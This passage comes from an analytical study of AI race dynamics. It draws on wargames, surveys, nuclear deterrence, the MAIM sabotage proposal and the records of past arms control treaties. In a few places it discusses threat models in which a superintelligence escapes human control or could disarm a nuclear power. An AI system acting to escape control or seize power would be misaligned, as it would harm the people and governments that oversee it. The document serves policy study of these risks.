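Participants in role-play exercises know more about the subject than most students do, and have far more freedom. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of a game called Intelligence Rising between September 2020 and July 2024, and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most sessions had eight to 12 participants, usually in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Teams divided their resources between AI research and policy, and could keep their actions secret from other teams. At least 39 sessions included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

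Teams in the game struggled to reach agreements and struggled even more to keep them. They commonly deceived one another. In the report's example, a company signs a treaty against advancing AI before safety research is complete, then carries on in secret. States that had been racing often opened negotiations near the end, but usually could not find terms that suited both. Even when they rushed through an agreement, members often defected, and cyber or military conflict followed in the last minutes of play. In the sessions that went best, teams saw the danger early, built trust over years of game time and made treaties with rigorous verification.

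The late betrayals may be partly due to players knowing roughly when a session will end. Dal Bó and Fréchette describe a collapse of cooperation near the end as typical of games with a known last round. But a government that believed AGI was months away might feel the same pressure, so the game's ending could be realistic even if the session's time limit caused it.

Treating these sessions as data raises larger problems. The three facilitators designed the game, decided what happened when players tried something the rules did not cover, and wrote the report, largely from memory. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 sessions. When treaties with strong verification worked well, this was partly because the facilitators judged that they would. The facilitators acknowledge these biases.

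The results also depend on who played the roles. Twenty-one sessions took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, so most of the people who played Chinese leaders were probably outsiders guessing how those leaders would act. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that even American players struggled to switch from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other.

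A war game can therefore show how a state might cheat, but not how likely it is to do so. A treaty drafter who had thought only about secret government laboratories might learn from Intelligence Rising that a company could keep working after its government has signed, or that spies could steal research that a state has promised not to do itself.

### What people say they would do

Surveys reach many more people than war games do, and leaders who need votes have reason to care about the answers. Roussel and colleagues saw worry about AI in opinion polls, but people who worry about AI may not support restraint while a rival carries on. Asking only whether AI development should slow down mixes three cases: a limit that China accepts, one that it rejects, and one that it accepts but may be breaking. To measure support for restraint, a survey would have to ask about each case separately. Someone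 who supports the first limit might reject the second out of fear, and answer the third according to how much they trust inspectors.

Even when a survey question is well worded, people can answer it without consequence. In the Magdeburg experiment, a majority of students described themselves as averse to risk, but this had no discernible effect on how they played. Students facing an unknown threshold pledged nearly 16 chips each on average and gave about eight. They knew that keeping their pledges would soon cost them money. Voters expect no such loss when they tell a pollster that their country should hold back even if its rival does not. A government that relied on their support could lose it at the first report of a rival's breakthrough.

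Experts who are surveyed may judge better than the public whether a violation would be dangerous or easy to detect, but they don't decide whether to keep a treaty. Their answers are most useful as estimates of the quantities in the models, such as the chance of losing control or the length of a rival's lead. Officials' estimates would be closer to the beliefs that drive policy, but officials who hope to gain something in negotiations have reason to distort their answers.

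## Mutually assured destruction and its proposed counterpart for AI

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could each have destroyed the other, but neither tried. Some strategists hope that a similar threat could restrain a race to superintelligence.

### How mutual vulnerability deters

Mutually assured destruction (MAD) depends on second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with devastating effect after a nuclear attack. Suppose state A is considering a surprise attack on state B. A's missiles might destroy most of B's bombers and missile silos, but B also has submarines at sea that A can't find. The submarines' missiles can destroy A's cities, and A has no defence against them. A would lose far more than it could gain, so it doesn't attack. If A has submarines too, B is deterred for the same reason.

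Tan, whose model of the AGI race appeared earlier, also models a nuclear first strike. *V* is what a state would gain from a successful strike, *D* is the damage it would suffer from retaliation, and π is the chance that the strike destroys the rival's forces before they can respond. In this model, ignoring the cost of the attack itself, a strike is worthwhile only if *V* is greater than (1 − π)*D*/π. If *D* is 1,000, the gain must exceed 9,000 when π is 10 per cent, 1,000 when it is 50 per cent and only about 10 when it is 99 per cent. More destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive, but this protection disappears as π approaches 100 per cent.

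Secure forces also give leaders time to check whether a warning is real. If B expected to lose all its missiles in an attack, it would have to fire them at the first warning, and A would have a reason to fire even sooner. A state whose submarines will survive an attack can wait. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missile launches, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm.

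Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, used "assured destruction" as a measure of how many weapons were enough. American forces had to be able to absorb a surprise attack and then kill roughly a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The Pentagon estimated that 400 one-megaton warheads would kill about 30 per cent of the population and destroy about three quarters of industry, and that another 400 would kill only a further 9 per cent and do almost no more damage to industry. McNamara used this measure to resist the armed services' requests for more weapons. The measure did not describe American war plans, which still aimed many warheads at Soviet forces.

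In 1971 Donald Brennan, a strategist at the Hudson Institute who favoured missile defence, added "mutual" to "assured destruction" and pointed out that the initials spelled MAD. He thought it perverse for a government to leave its own people undefended as a matter of policy.

Critics argue that missile defence helps the side that strikes first. Suppose states A and B each have 5,000 warheads, and A builds 500 interceptors that can each stop one. If B launches everything, 4,500 warheads get through. But if A strikes first and destroys 4,500 of B's warheads, its interceptors can stop the 500 that B has left to retaliate with. B might respond to this threat by building more warheads, or by planning to fire earlier in a crisis.

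### A treaty that protected vulnerability

In the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stay vulnerable by not building nationwide missile defences. Each could defend two areas with up to 100 interceptors apiece, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one area each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, while the United States shut down its only site, in North Dakota, within months of completing it.

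A nationwide missile defence, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty banned, would have been slow to build and hard to hide, because it needs large radars that take years to build and that satellites can photograph. In 1983 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was building a radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet Union admitted the violation only in 1989. One radar could not protect it from thousands of warheads, and the treaty survived. Under a ban on superintelligence, six years would be far too long to spend arguing over a violation.

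The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended when the United States openly withdrew in June 2002, after President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001. Bush did not accuse Russia of cheating. He wanted defences against terrorists and what his administration called rogue states, none of which had been a party to the treaty. Threats from outside the two-state agreement were thus part of the reason it ended, although many American supporters of missile defence had wanted to escape the treaty since the 1980s.

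Vladimir Putin called the withdrawal a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. Russia still had enough warheads to overwhelm any defence that the United States could soon build. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, writes that the withdrawal and Russian worries about American missile defence appear to have contributed later to new weapons designed to avoid such defences. One is Poseidon, a long-range nuclear-powered torpedo.

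### The arms race that continued

Both countries kept building nuclear weapons after they could destroy each other's cities, though they could have stopped then if that ability were all that mattered. They fitted several warheads to each missile and made them accurate enough to hit missile silos. By 1990 each had about 10,000 long-range warheads. Counterforce weapons, which are meant for attacking an enemy's nuclear forces, raise π in Tan's formula. A government may also want them to limit the damage if war breaks out.

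Brendan Rittenhouse Green argues in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020) that American leaders did not trust the nuclear stalemate to last. They sought a counterforce advantage during the 1970s and 1980s, and used arms control partly to shift the competition from the number of weapons to their quality, where the United States was ahead. In work with Austin Long, Green also found that Soviet leaders doubted whether enough of their forces would survive an attack.

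In *The End of MAD?* (2006), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press modelled an American surprise attack on Russia and found that it had a good chance of destroying every Russian weapon able to reach the United States. They later argued that better accuracy and sensors were making nuclear forces everywhere easier to destroy. Their 2006 model assumed that Russia's forces were on peacetime alert and had no warning, and no president could have tested such an attack before risking American cities on it.

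MAD may therefore have prevented a war without persuading either side to accept being vulnerable. Domestic politics and the arms industry also encouraged the build-up, so its size is a poor measure of how much leaders doubted their deterrent. But a similar deterrent for AI could leave states competing hard in everything except the final step it is meant to prevent.

The absence of nuclear war is also weak evidence that MAD is safe. Even if the risk had been 1 per cent a year since the first Soviet test in 1949, the chance of reaching 2026 without a nuclear war would have been about 46 per cent. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider it almost certain that deterrence will eventually fail, and warn that its success so far has made governments complacent.

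### From missiles to AI

MAD deters states from using weapons they already have, while a limit on AI is meant to stop a state from building something. Such a limit is more like efforts to stop new countries from getting the bomb, where even a much stronger state may hesitate to use force. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it, even though China could not have struck back at the United States.

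A state attacked with nuclear weapons can also retaliate, while the loser of an AI race might not be able to. Tan's model assumes that coming second is worth almost nothing, which would leave the loser unable to punish the winner for going first.

Fearon answers that the loser would still have its nuclear weapons. To disarm it, the winner would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them together. An AGI could not reliably estimate the chance of success of even a very good plan without real tests. The defender could also add decoys, choose its movements at random or smuggle warheads into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon points to North Korea, whose economy is tiny compared with America's but whose nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade.

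If Fearon is right, the nuclear weapons a state has today would still give it a second strike if it lost an AI race. They could protect it from invasion, but not from economic decline or an AI that had escaped human control. Fearon offers no considered view on the danger of an escaped AI. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people who speculate about whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. That is a good reason not to be too confident in Fearon's conclusion, but it is not evidence that such an attack would work.

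Threats from AI are also harder to see than nuclear threats. A missile launch is a distinct event that sensors can look for, even if they sometimes give false alarms. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI like planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise. Two governments might therefore disagree about which of them was ahead. A state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack had already compromised its forces. If both sides expected to win, war would be more likely. Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that the superpowers developed the ideas and diplomacy behind MAD over many years, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months.

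The danger of losing control of a superintelligence could deter a state from racing to build one even without any threat from outside, whereas a nuclear attacker mostly has to fear the victim's response. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. But the danger can deter only governments that believe in it. Cold War leaders had seen Hiroshima and hundreds of nuclear tests, while no leader has seen a superintelligence escape. Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make them less likely to attack a rival's project but also less careful with their own.

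### The MAIM proposal

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the best-known attempt to adapt nuclear deterrence to AI. They argue that a state's bid for AI dominance endangers its rivals whatever happens, because the state can dominate everyone else if it keeps control of its superintelligence, and everyone is at risk if it loses control. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished, and the prospect of sabotage should discourage any state from starting one.

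The threatened responses begin with covert interference in the training of AI models, then escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest response gives the other side a chance to stop.

| | MAD | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What the threat is meant to prevent** | The use of existing weapons | The building of a superintelligence |
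| **When a state carries out the threat** | After an attack | Before the rival's project succeeds |
| **What each side must be able to do** | Retaliate after being hit | Find and disable the rival's project |
| **What a state risks by waiting** | Little, if its forces can survive | Possibly its independence |

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr, a political scientist at RAND, argues that MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. The Cold War stayed peaceful, he says, because neither side could gain from a first strike, whereas MAIM is based on striking first. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to several critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer that MAIM was never supposed to meet MAD's conditions. They describe the parallel as a teaching aid and compare MAIM instead to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They say MAIM does not need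 forces that survive an attack, or even proof of who carried out an act of sabotage. This is a fair defence of the proposal, but it also means that decades without nuclear war provide little evidence about whether MAIM would work.

MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) lists seven conditions that MAIM needs to work as a deterrent. States have to draw a red line that a rival would cross before becoming dangerous, and they have to be able to monitor and explain that line. The state making the threat needs the means and the will to carry it out. The threatened harm has to exceed the possible gain, and the government under threat has to take both into account when it acts.

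The sixth condition is hard to meet when the prize is so large. Suppose that holding back is worth 0, completing a superintelligence is worth 100, and losing a project to sabotage is worth −10. A state does better by racing unless sabotage has more than a 91 per cent chance of succeeding. If rivals also threaten wider punishment, so that losing a project is worth −100, a 50 per cent chance is enough to deter racing, but the threat is much more dangerous to carry out. Fear of losing control also makes racing easier to deter. If a completed project has a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophe worth −500, its expected value falls from 100 to 40. An 80 per cent chance of successful sabotage is then enough, even if losing the project is worth only −10.

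MIRI doubts that sabotage could be so reliable. Developers can restore an earlier version of a damaged model. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11 per cent of those it could have. In role-play exercises that MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams commonly sabotaged each other, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. Root's model reaches a similar equilibrium of mutual sabotage.

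Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. That state would have to spend money on protecting its project, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid attack. If it continued anyway, other states would learn how hostile its intentions were. This aim is more plausible than preventing anyone from building superintelligence, but much more modest.

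### Knowing when to act

A state that relies on sabotage must know when its rival is getting close to superintelligence. Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, identifies two possible mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips for an ordinary cloud-computing service and attack a harmless project. Or they might watch the chips and miss a better training method, as many American officials and developers did before the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025. A sudden breakthrough might leave no time to correct either mistake. Spying to measure a rival's progress can also look much like spying to steal its research.

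A simple calculation shows why poor information is so dangerous here. Suppose domination by a rival would do a state 100 units of harm, sabotage would prevent it half the time, and retaliation and the other risks of sabotage would do 20 units of harm. The state gains by attacking once it sees more than a 40 per cent chance that the rival is about to succeed. If domination would do 400 units of harm, the threshold falls to 10 per cent, and if the state's estimate is accurate, nine out of ten attacks at that threshold would hit a project that was not about to succeed. A greater fear of disaster therefore leads states to attack on weaker evidence under MAIM, whereas under MAD it makes leaders more reluctant to strike.

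Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility could lead to early or mistaken attacks, but they argue that the race itself creates this danger. Governments would fear a rival's superintelligence even if no one had proposed MAIM, and inspections and regular talks would make mistakes less likely. They are right that abandoning MAIM would not remove the motive for sabotage, but governments that had accepted sabotage as normal policy might find it easier to order.

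Dispersed projects are harder still to watch and disable. Arnold notes that at least a dozen American laboratories work on the most advanced models, many at several sites. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that developers might hide data centres underground or spread training across many places. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that today's leading projects need billions of dollars' worth of chips in data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily bury them. Protecting a project would take time and money that a state racing to develop AI would rather spend on research. Their answer is persuasive for the near term. They hope only that MAIM will hold for some years, until states can replace it with a system that is easier to verify.

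### Drawing the line

Hendrycks and Khoja's main red line is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human involvement and build their own successors. They say that in most projections this would take months or years to produce a superintelligence, so rivals would have time to act.

Wildeford and Delaney object that a state could approach such a line in small steps, none of them alarming enough to justify an attack. According to Rendall and colleagues, AI coding agents already play a crucial role in building AI, so the approach has arguably begun. A company could also have a few people approve the AI's decisions and deny that its research was fully autonomous. MIRI thinks the line comes too late, because by the time a rival has AI that can do research by itself, very little may separate permitted work from a decisive advantage.

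In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have suggested that the United States would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have not said exactly how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no one has taken down the American power grid. States could also clarify their limits through regular talks, and mild sabotage could serve as a warning.

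But an attack on a power grid is sudden and has an obvious victim, while AI research advances a little every week. A government facing a vague red line would be in much the same position as the players in Barrett and Dannenberg's climate experiment who didn't know where the threshold was, because one more step would add only a little risk. A vague line might still deter a large, sudden expansion, which would carry a high risk of crossing it.

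### Carrying out the threat

The American nuclear threat that Hendrycks and Khoja cite also protects American data centres. If China believes that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a serious cyberattack, it has good reason not to launch one against an American AI project. Wildeford and Delaney make this point by citing the 2018 American nuclear policy. A state that makes such a threat can therefore deter rivals from sabotaging its AI projects, even though the risk of sabotage is supposed to restrain it.

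Mazarr and two RAND colleagues also question whether the threat is credible, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country starting a war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and think a government might take a similar risk if it could see that a rival's AI was improving explosively. A crisis over Taiwan, with its chip factories, could also turn into war more easily during an AI race.

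Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand the stakes. They point out that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They regard a bid for total dominance as aggression and sabotaging it as self-defence, and they think a series of escalating steps would let each side show that it was serious before anyone fired a missile. This might work if governments read each other's signals correctly, but one that mistook the first cyberattack for the start of a wider war could respond very differently.

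Oscar Delaney's review of the debate, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, has since put numbers on the argument for a case in which the United States is ahead. Delaney gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless, a 60 per cent chance that China would then respond with sabotage, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States would then back down. Multiplying the three gives about 25 per cent, which he presents as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months. But he counts the second step as fulfilled only if the sabotage itself causes a six-month delay, so his figures imply a 42 per cent chance of that delay and a 25 per cent chance that the United States also backs down. The difference of 17 percentage points covers cases in which China's attacks do serious damage and the United States refuses to stop,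 which are probably the most likely to end in war.

### Exposed or protected data centres

MAIM requires each side to leave its AI projects open to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid protecting them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation, and the original proposal favours building data centres in remote areas, where an attack would kill fewer people. Mazarr instead recommends that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that the United States hide, disperse and strengthen its own. He also wants the United States to improve its intelligence gathering, keep pace in AI and preserve its ability to retaliate.

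In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a similar approach. Drawing on what stabilised the nuclear rivalry, they want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and develop defences against AI-enabled weapons. Their strategy aims neither to win nor to slow the AI race, so it could reduce the risk of war without doing much about a superintelligence its makers could not control.

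Cold War strategists faced a similar choice between exposure and protection, but they could treat missiles and cities separately. Under MAD, protecting missiles was stabilising because it let a state wait before responding, while protecting cities was destabilising because it might let a state attack without fear of retaliation. A data centre resembles both, since stronger defences might reassure a government that it does not have to strike first, but might also shield a bid for dominance. Outside observers would be unable to tell which purpose the defences served.

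*Against racing to AGI* prefers mutual deterrence to an all-out race because it slows both sides. But the paper also argues that protecting AI projects could be destabilizing. If they became resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a missile strike, which would make the situation dangerously unstable.

Which plan is better depends partly on how fast AI improves. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small and uneven advances, so no single moment would give one country control over the rest. In that case, few situations would justify sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja think automated research could turn a lead of a few months into an overwhelming one, and then a well-protected data centre might be what a rival should tolerate least. Delaney points out that MAIM works best when AI improves at a moderate pace. If progress is too fast, rivals will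 not notice in time, and if it is too slow, the leader may never gain an advantage worth attacking. Mazarr acknowledges that governments' beliefs about the pace of progress may matter as much as the actual pace, so a government that wrongly expected a sudden leap could still start a war.

Other countries could also upset the balance. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of stealing the leaders' models or disrupting their work. An understanding between the United States and China might not reassure Russia, which would have less to lose if everyone's AI projects failed.

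### Replacing a treaty or enforcing one

MAIM could begin without any agreement, because intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology and prepare cyberattacks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that its simplest forms need no treaty, but that more stable forms include verification and enforcement. They see sabotage as the basis for later agreements, since a wary government would not accept a halt to AI development without a way to detect and stop violations. Sabotage would also let members of a large agreement punish a defector by disabling its project, when otherwise they could do so only by giving up their own restraint.

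But without agreed rules, each government would decide for itself what counted as a bid for dominance, and it could attack a rival's project while racing ahead with its own. Delaney thinks that if China did this, the United States would probably escalate, and that the United States would be more willing to slow down if China also slowed down. Brundage similarly distinguishes a pre-emptive strike from force used against a state that has broken well-defined safety standards. A treaty could set those standards, and it could also put the red line much earlier, as MIRI recommends, by limiting chip production or large concentrations of compute. MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, later combined such limits with a right to sabotage or attack violators.

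The threat of sabotage could, however, make inspections harder to negotiate. MIRI argues that the original proposal is circular, because states are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections but need inspections to know when sabotage is justified. The threat would also worsen the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe, since an inspector who learns how a data centre gets its power and connects its chips also learns how to disable it. That vulnerability is intended under MAIM, but each government would have to trust the other not to exploit it before a violation.

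A treaty could limit how heavily states protect their largest data centres, much as the ABM Treaty limited interceptors, so that neither side would have to guess why the other was building stronger defences. Governments would probably find this harder to accept than the ABM Treaty. In 1972, neither side could build a defence capable of stopping the other's arsenal, so each gave up little by promising not to try. An AI treaty would require governments to leave some of their most valuable computers exposed, and criminals, terrorists and other states could exploit the same weaknesses. The United States left the ABM Treaty after 30 years because it wanted to defend itself against threats from outside the treaty, and the same concern might keep governments from signing an AI treaty at all.

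## What happened to past arms control treaties

The ABM Treaty survived a Soviet violation and ended years later because of threats from countries that never joined it. Other arms control treaties have ended or lasted for different reasons.

| Treaty | What it limited | How members checked | Who broke it or left | Time until others noticed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Washington Naval Treaty (1922)** | Battleships, aircraft carriers and the size of cruisers | Notices of new ships | Italy and Japan built oversized cruisers; Japan later left | More than 4 years for one Italian cruiser | Ended in 1936 |
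| **Biological Weapons Convention (1972)** | All biological weapons | No inspections | Soviet Union | 5 years for suspicion, 14 for firm evidence | In force |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968)** | Nuclear weapons in all but five member states | International inspections | Iraq; North Korea, which later left | About 9 years for Iraq, 3 for North Korea | In force |
| **INF Treaty (1987)** | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections until 2001, then intelligence | Russia, according to the United States, which then left | 5 years at most | Ended in 2019 |
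| **Ottawa Convention (1997)** | Anti-personnel landmines | Members' own annual reports | Five members near Russia left | No lag, as they gave notice | In force, with fewer members |

### Treaties without inspectors

The Washington Naval Treaty stopped a race to build battleships among the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. Members told one another when they started a ship and how big it would be, and relied on diplomats and spies to learn the rest. This worked well for battleships, which take years to build in ports that outsiders can watch. Vaynman and Volpe point out in *Dual Use Deception* that disguising a warship as a merchant vessel was possible but made it a worse warship.

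Outsiders could count a navy's ships but could not check how much they weighed. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons, but Italy and Japan built several heavier ones. In August 1936 the Italian cruiser *Gorizia* put into Gibraltar for repairs after an explosion on board, and the British worked out that the ship, which had been in service for more than four years, was over the limit. A slightly heavier cruiser was no great danger to the British navy, and Britain did not leave the treaty over it.

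Japan ended the Washington Naval Treaty by leaving openly. Its navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage, but American codebreakers had read Tokyo's instructions to its negotiators, so the United States knew that Japan would settle for 60. Many Japanese officers resented the ratio, and in December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice. Japanese designers were by then working on the battleship *Yamato*, which was to be almost twice the treaty's maximum size. Other members learned from the notice that Japan would soon be free of the treaty's limits, but not what it planned to build.

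The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections. A member that suspected another could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1973, a year after signing, the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that developed biological weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it until Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of one of the laboratories, fled to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992.

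The Soviet Union cheated on a huge scale, but the treaty survived. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed, partly because its nuclear weapons made them unnecessary, and the Soviet programme did not change that judgement. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too. His account is convenient for him, but if it is true, the lack of inspections harmed both sides, because the West could not discover the Soviet programme and the Soviet Union could not confirm that the American one had ended.

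In the 1990s, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over adding inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspectors would miss violations and expose commercial and defence secrets. These objections reflect the conflict between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### What inspectors found and missed

Inspectors can fail if they look only where a state invites them. Under the NPT, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally checked that a state's declared nuclear material was not going missing. Iraq declared its reactors at Tuwaitha but hid its work on enriching uranium, some of it in other buildings on the same site. IAEA inspectors visited regularly and found nothing wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, it had to admit inspectors with far wider powers, and within months they uncovered the programme,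 which had been running since about 1982.

The IAEA's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare much more, including its uranium mines and factories that make enrichment equipment. Inspectors can visit undeclared places at short notice and swab for dust that may hold traces of uranium or plutonium. About 140 states have brought the protocol into force. But it is voluntary, so a government that plans to cheat can refuse it, although refusing raises suspicion.

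In North Korea, unlike in Iraq, inspectors caught the cheating quickly but nobody stopped it. The country joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. Within months, their samples contradicted its account of how much plutonium it had separated. The United States considered bombing North Korea's main nuclear site in 1994 but feared a war that would devastate Seoul, so it negotiated a freeze on plutonium production instead. In 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, and in 2003 it left the treaty. It tested a bomb in 2006, 14 years after the first evidence of cheating.

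*Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, published by the American think tank CSIS, notes that no country other than North Korea has withdrawn from the treaty and that none has produced nuclear weapons while under its inspections. But North Korea's case shows that a state can do much of the preparation as a member and finish the work after withdrawing.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty had some of the most intrusive inspections of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed 2,692 missiles by 1991, and each stationed inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories. The inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. According to American intelligence, Russia began flight tests of a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the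 treaty allowed for testing sea-based missiles, and over short distances from a mobile one. Each test could look legal by itself, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range.

The United States raised a suspected violation of the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty with Russia in 2013, accused it publicly in 2014 and left the treaty in August 2019. Russia denied the violation throughout. American inspectors might have missed the new missile even if inspections had continued, because they had been watching a different factory. The five years of argument after 2014 matter as much as the five years before 2013, because the American government had concluded that Russia was cheating and still had no response that would make it stop.

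China was another reason the United States withdrew. It had never joined the treaty, and had built hundreds of missiles of a kind the treaty barred the United States from having.

### Leaving because of a non-party

The Ottawa Convention on landmines lost members even though nobody had cheated. Russia had never joined, and it used landmines heavily after invading Ukraine. During 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave six months' notice of withdrawal, and by the end of February 2026 all five had left. The convention does not let a member complete its withdrawal during a war, so Ukraine announced that it was suspending its obligations instead.

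Finland and Poland joined the convention in 2012 even though Russia had never been a member. An invasion later seemed more likely, which made it seem riskier to be without mines. The five departures came close together, but the states seem to have been reacting to the same danger rather than to each other's departures. More than 150 members remain. A minefield in Finland does no harm to farmers in Angola or Cambodia, so the convention still achieves most of its purpose without the countries that left.

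New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026, after the two governments had used its only extension. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads. Most of its checks had ended before it expired. Inspections stopped during the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, saying it would respect the numerical limits. Defense News' *Russia will uphold nuclear weapons limits of expired treaty, foreign minister says* (2026) reports that the suspension left neither inspections nor exchanges of data. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes an American assessment that in 2024 Russia "may have exceeded the deployed warhead limit by a small number". Without inspectors, the United States could not be sure, because satellites can count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile.

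In September 2025 Russia offered to keep to New START's limits for another year without verification. President Trump at first called this a good idea, but then declined. A week after the treaty expired, foreign minister Sergei Lavrov said Russia would observe the limits for as long as the United States did, according to Internazionale's *Russia says it won’t breach limits of expired nuclear treaty* (2026). Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. The Arms Control Association's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* reports that Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American team that negotiated the treaty, warned senators that Russia could sprint ahead in adding warheads to missiles if the United States ignored Russia's offer. Such informal restraint might last between two states in a trust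 dilemma, but they have no agreed way to reassure each other.

China was again an obstacle to replacing New START. It was never a party to the treaty, and *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) estimates that it has about 600 warheads, with more in production. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and that six months after New START expired there was no American-Russian dialogue at all. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

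On 19 November Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but gave no timetable. China has consistently rejected three-way talks on cutting arsenals because its own is much smaller (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). Trump said that morning that China would stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". In one small sign of movement, Xi's statement left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts before it negotiates, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026).

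In both the INF Treaty and New START, two rivals accepted limits while a third state was too weak to matter much, and one of the rivals lost interest as the third state grew stronger. The United States or China could likewise lose interest in an AI agreement between them if another country caught up.

### Whether treaties cause restraint

Most states have kept most of these treaties, but as Downs and colleagues argue, a good record may only mean that the terms were easy to meet. Governments also tend to join the treaties they expect to keep, and this selection bias can make a useless treaty look effective.

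Suppose that 90 of 100 states do not want nuclear weapons and all join a treaty against them. Of the ten that do want them, two join and eight stay out. One of the two and four of the eight start a weapons programme, as they would have done without the treaty. About 1 per cent of the 92 members then have a programme, compared with 50 per cent of the eight non-members, even though the treaty has stopped nobody.

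The effect of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) on proliferation is hard to measure. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* lists 13 statistical studies, of which six found less proliferation among members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. Few countries have sought nuclear weapons, and they kept the dates of their programmes secret, so reclassifying a few cases can change a study's result.

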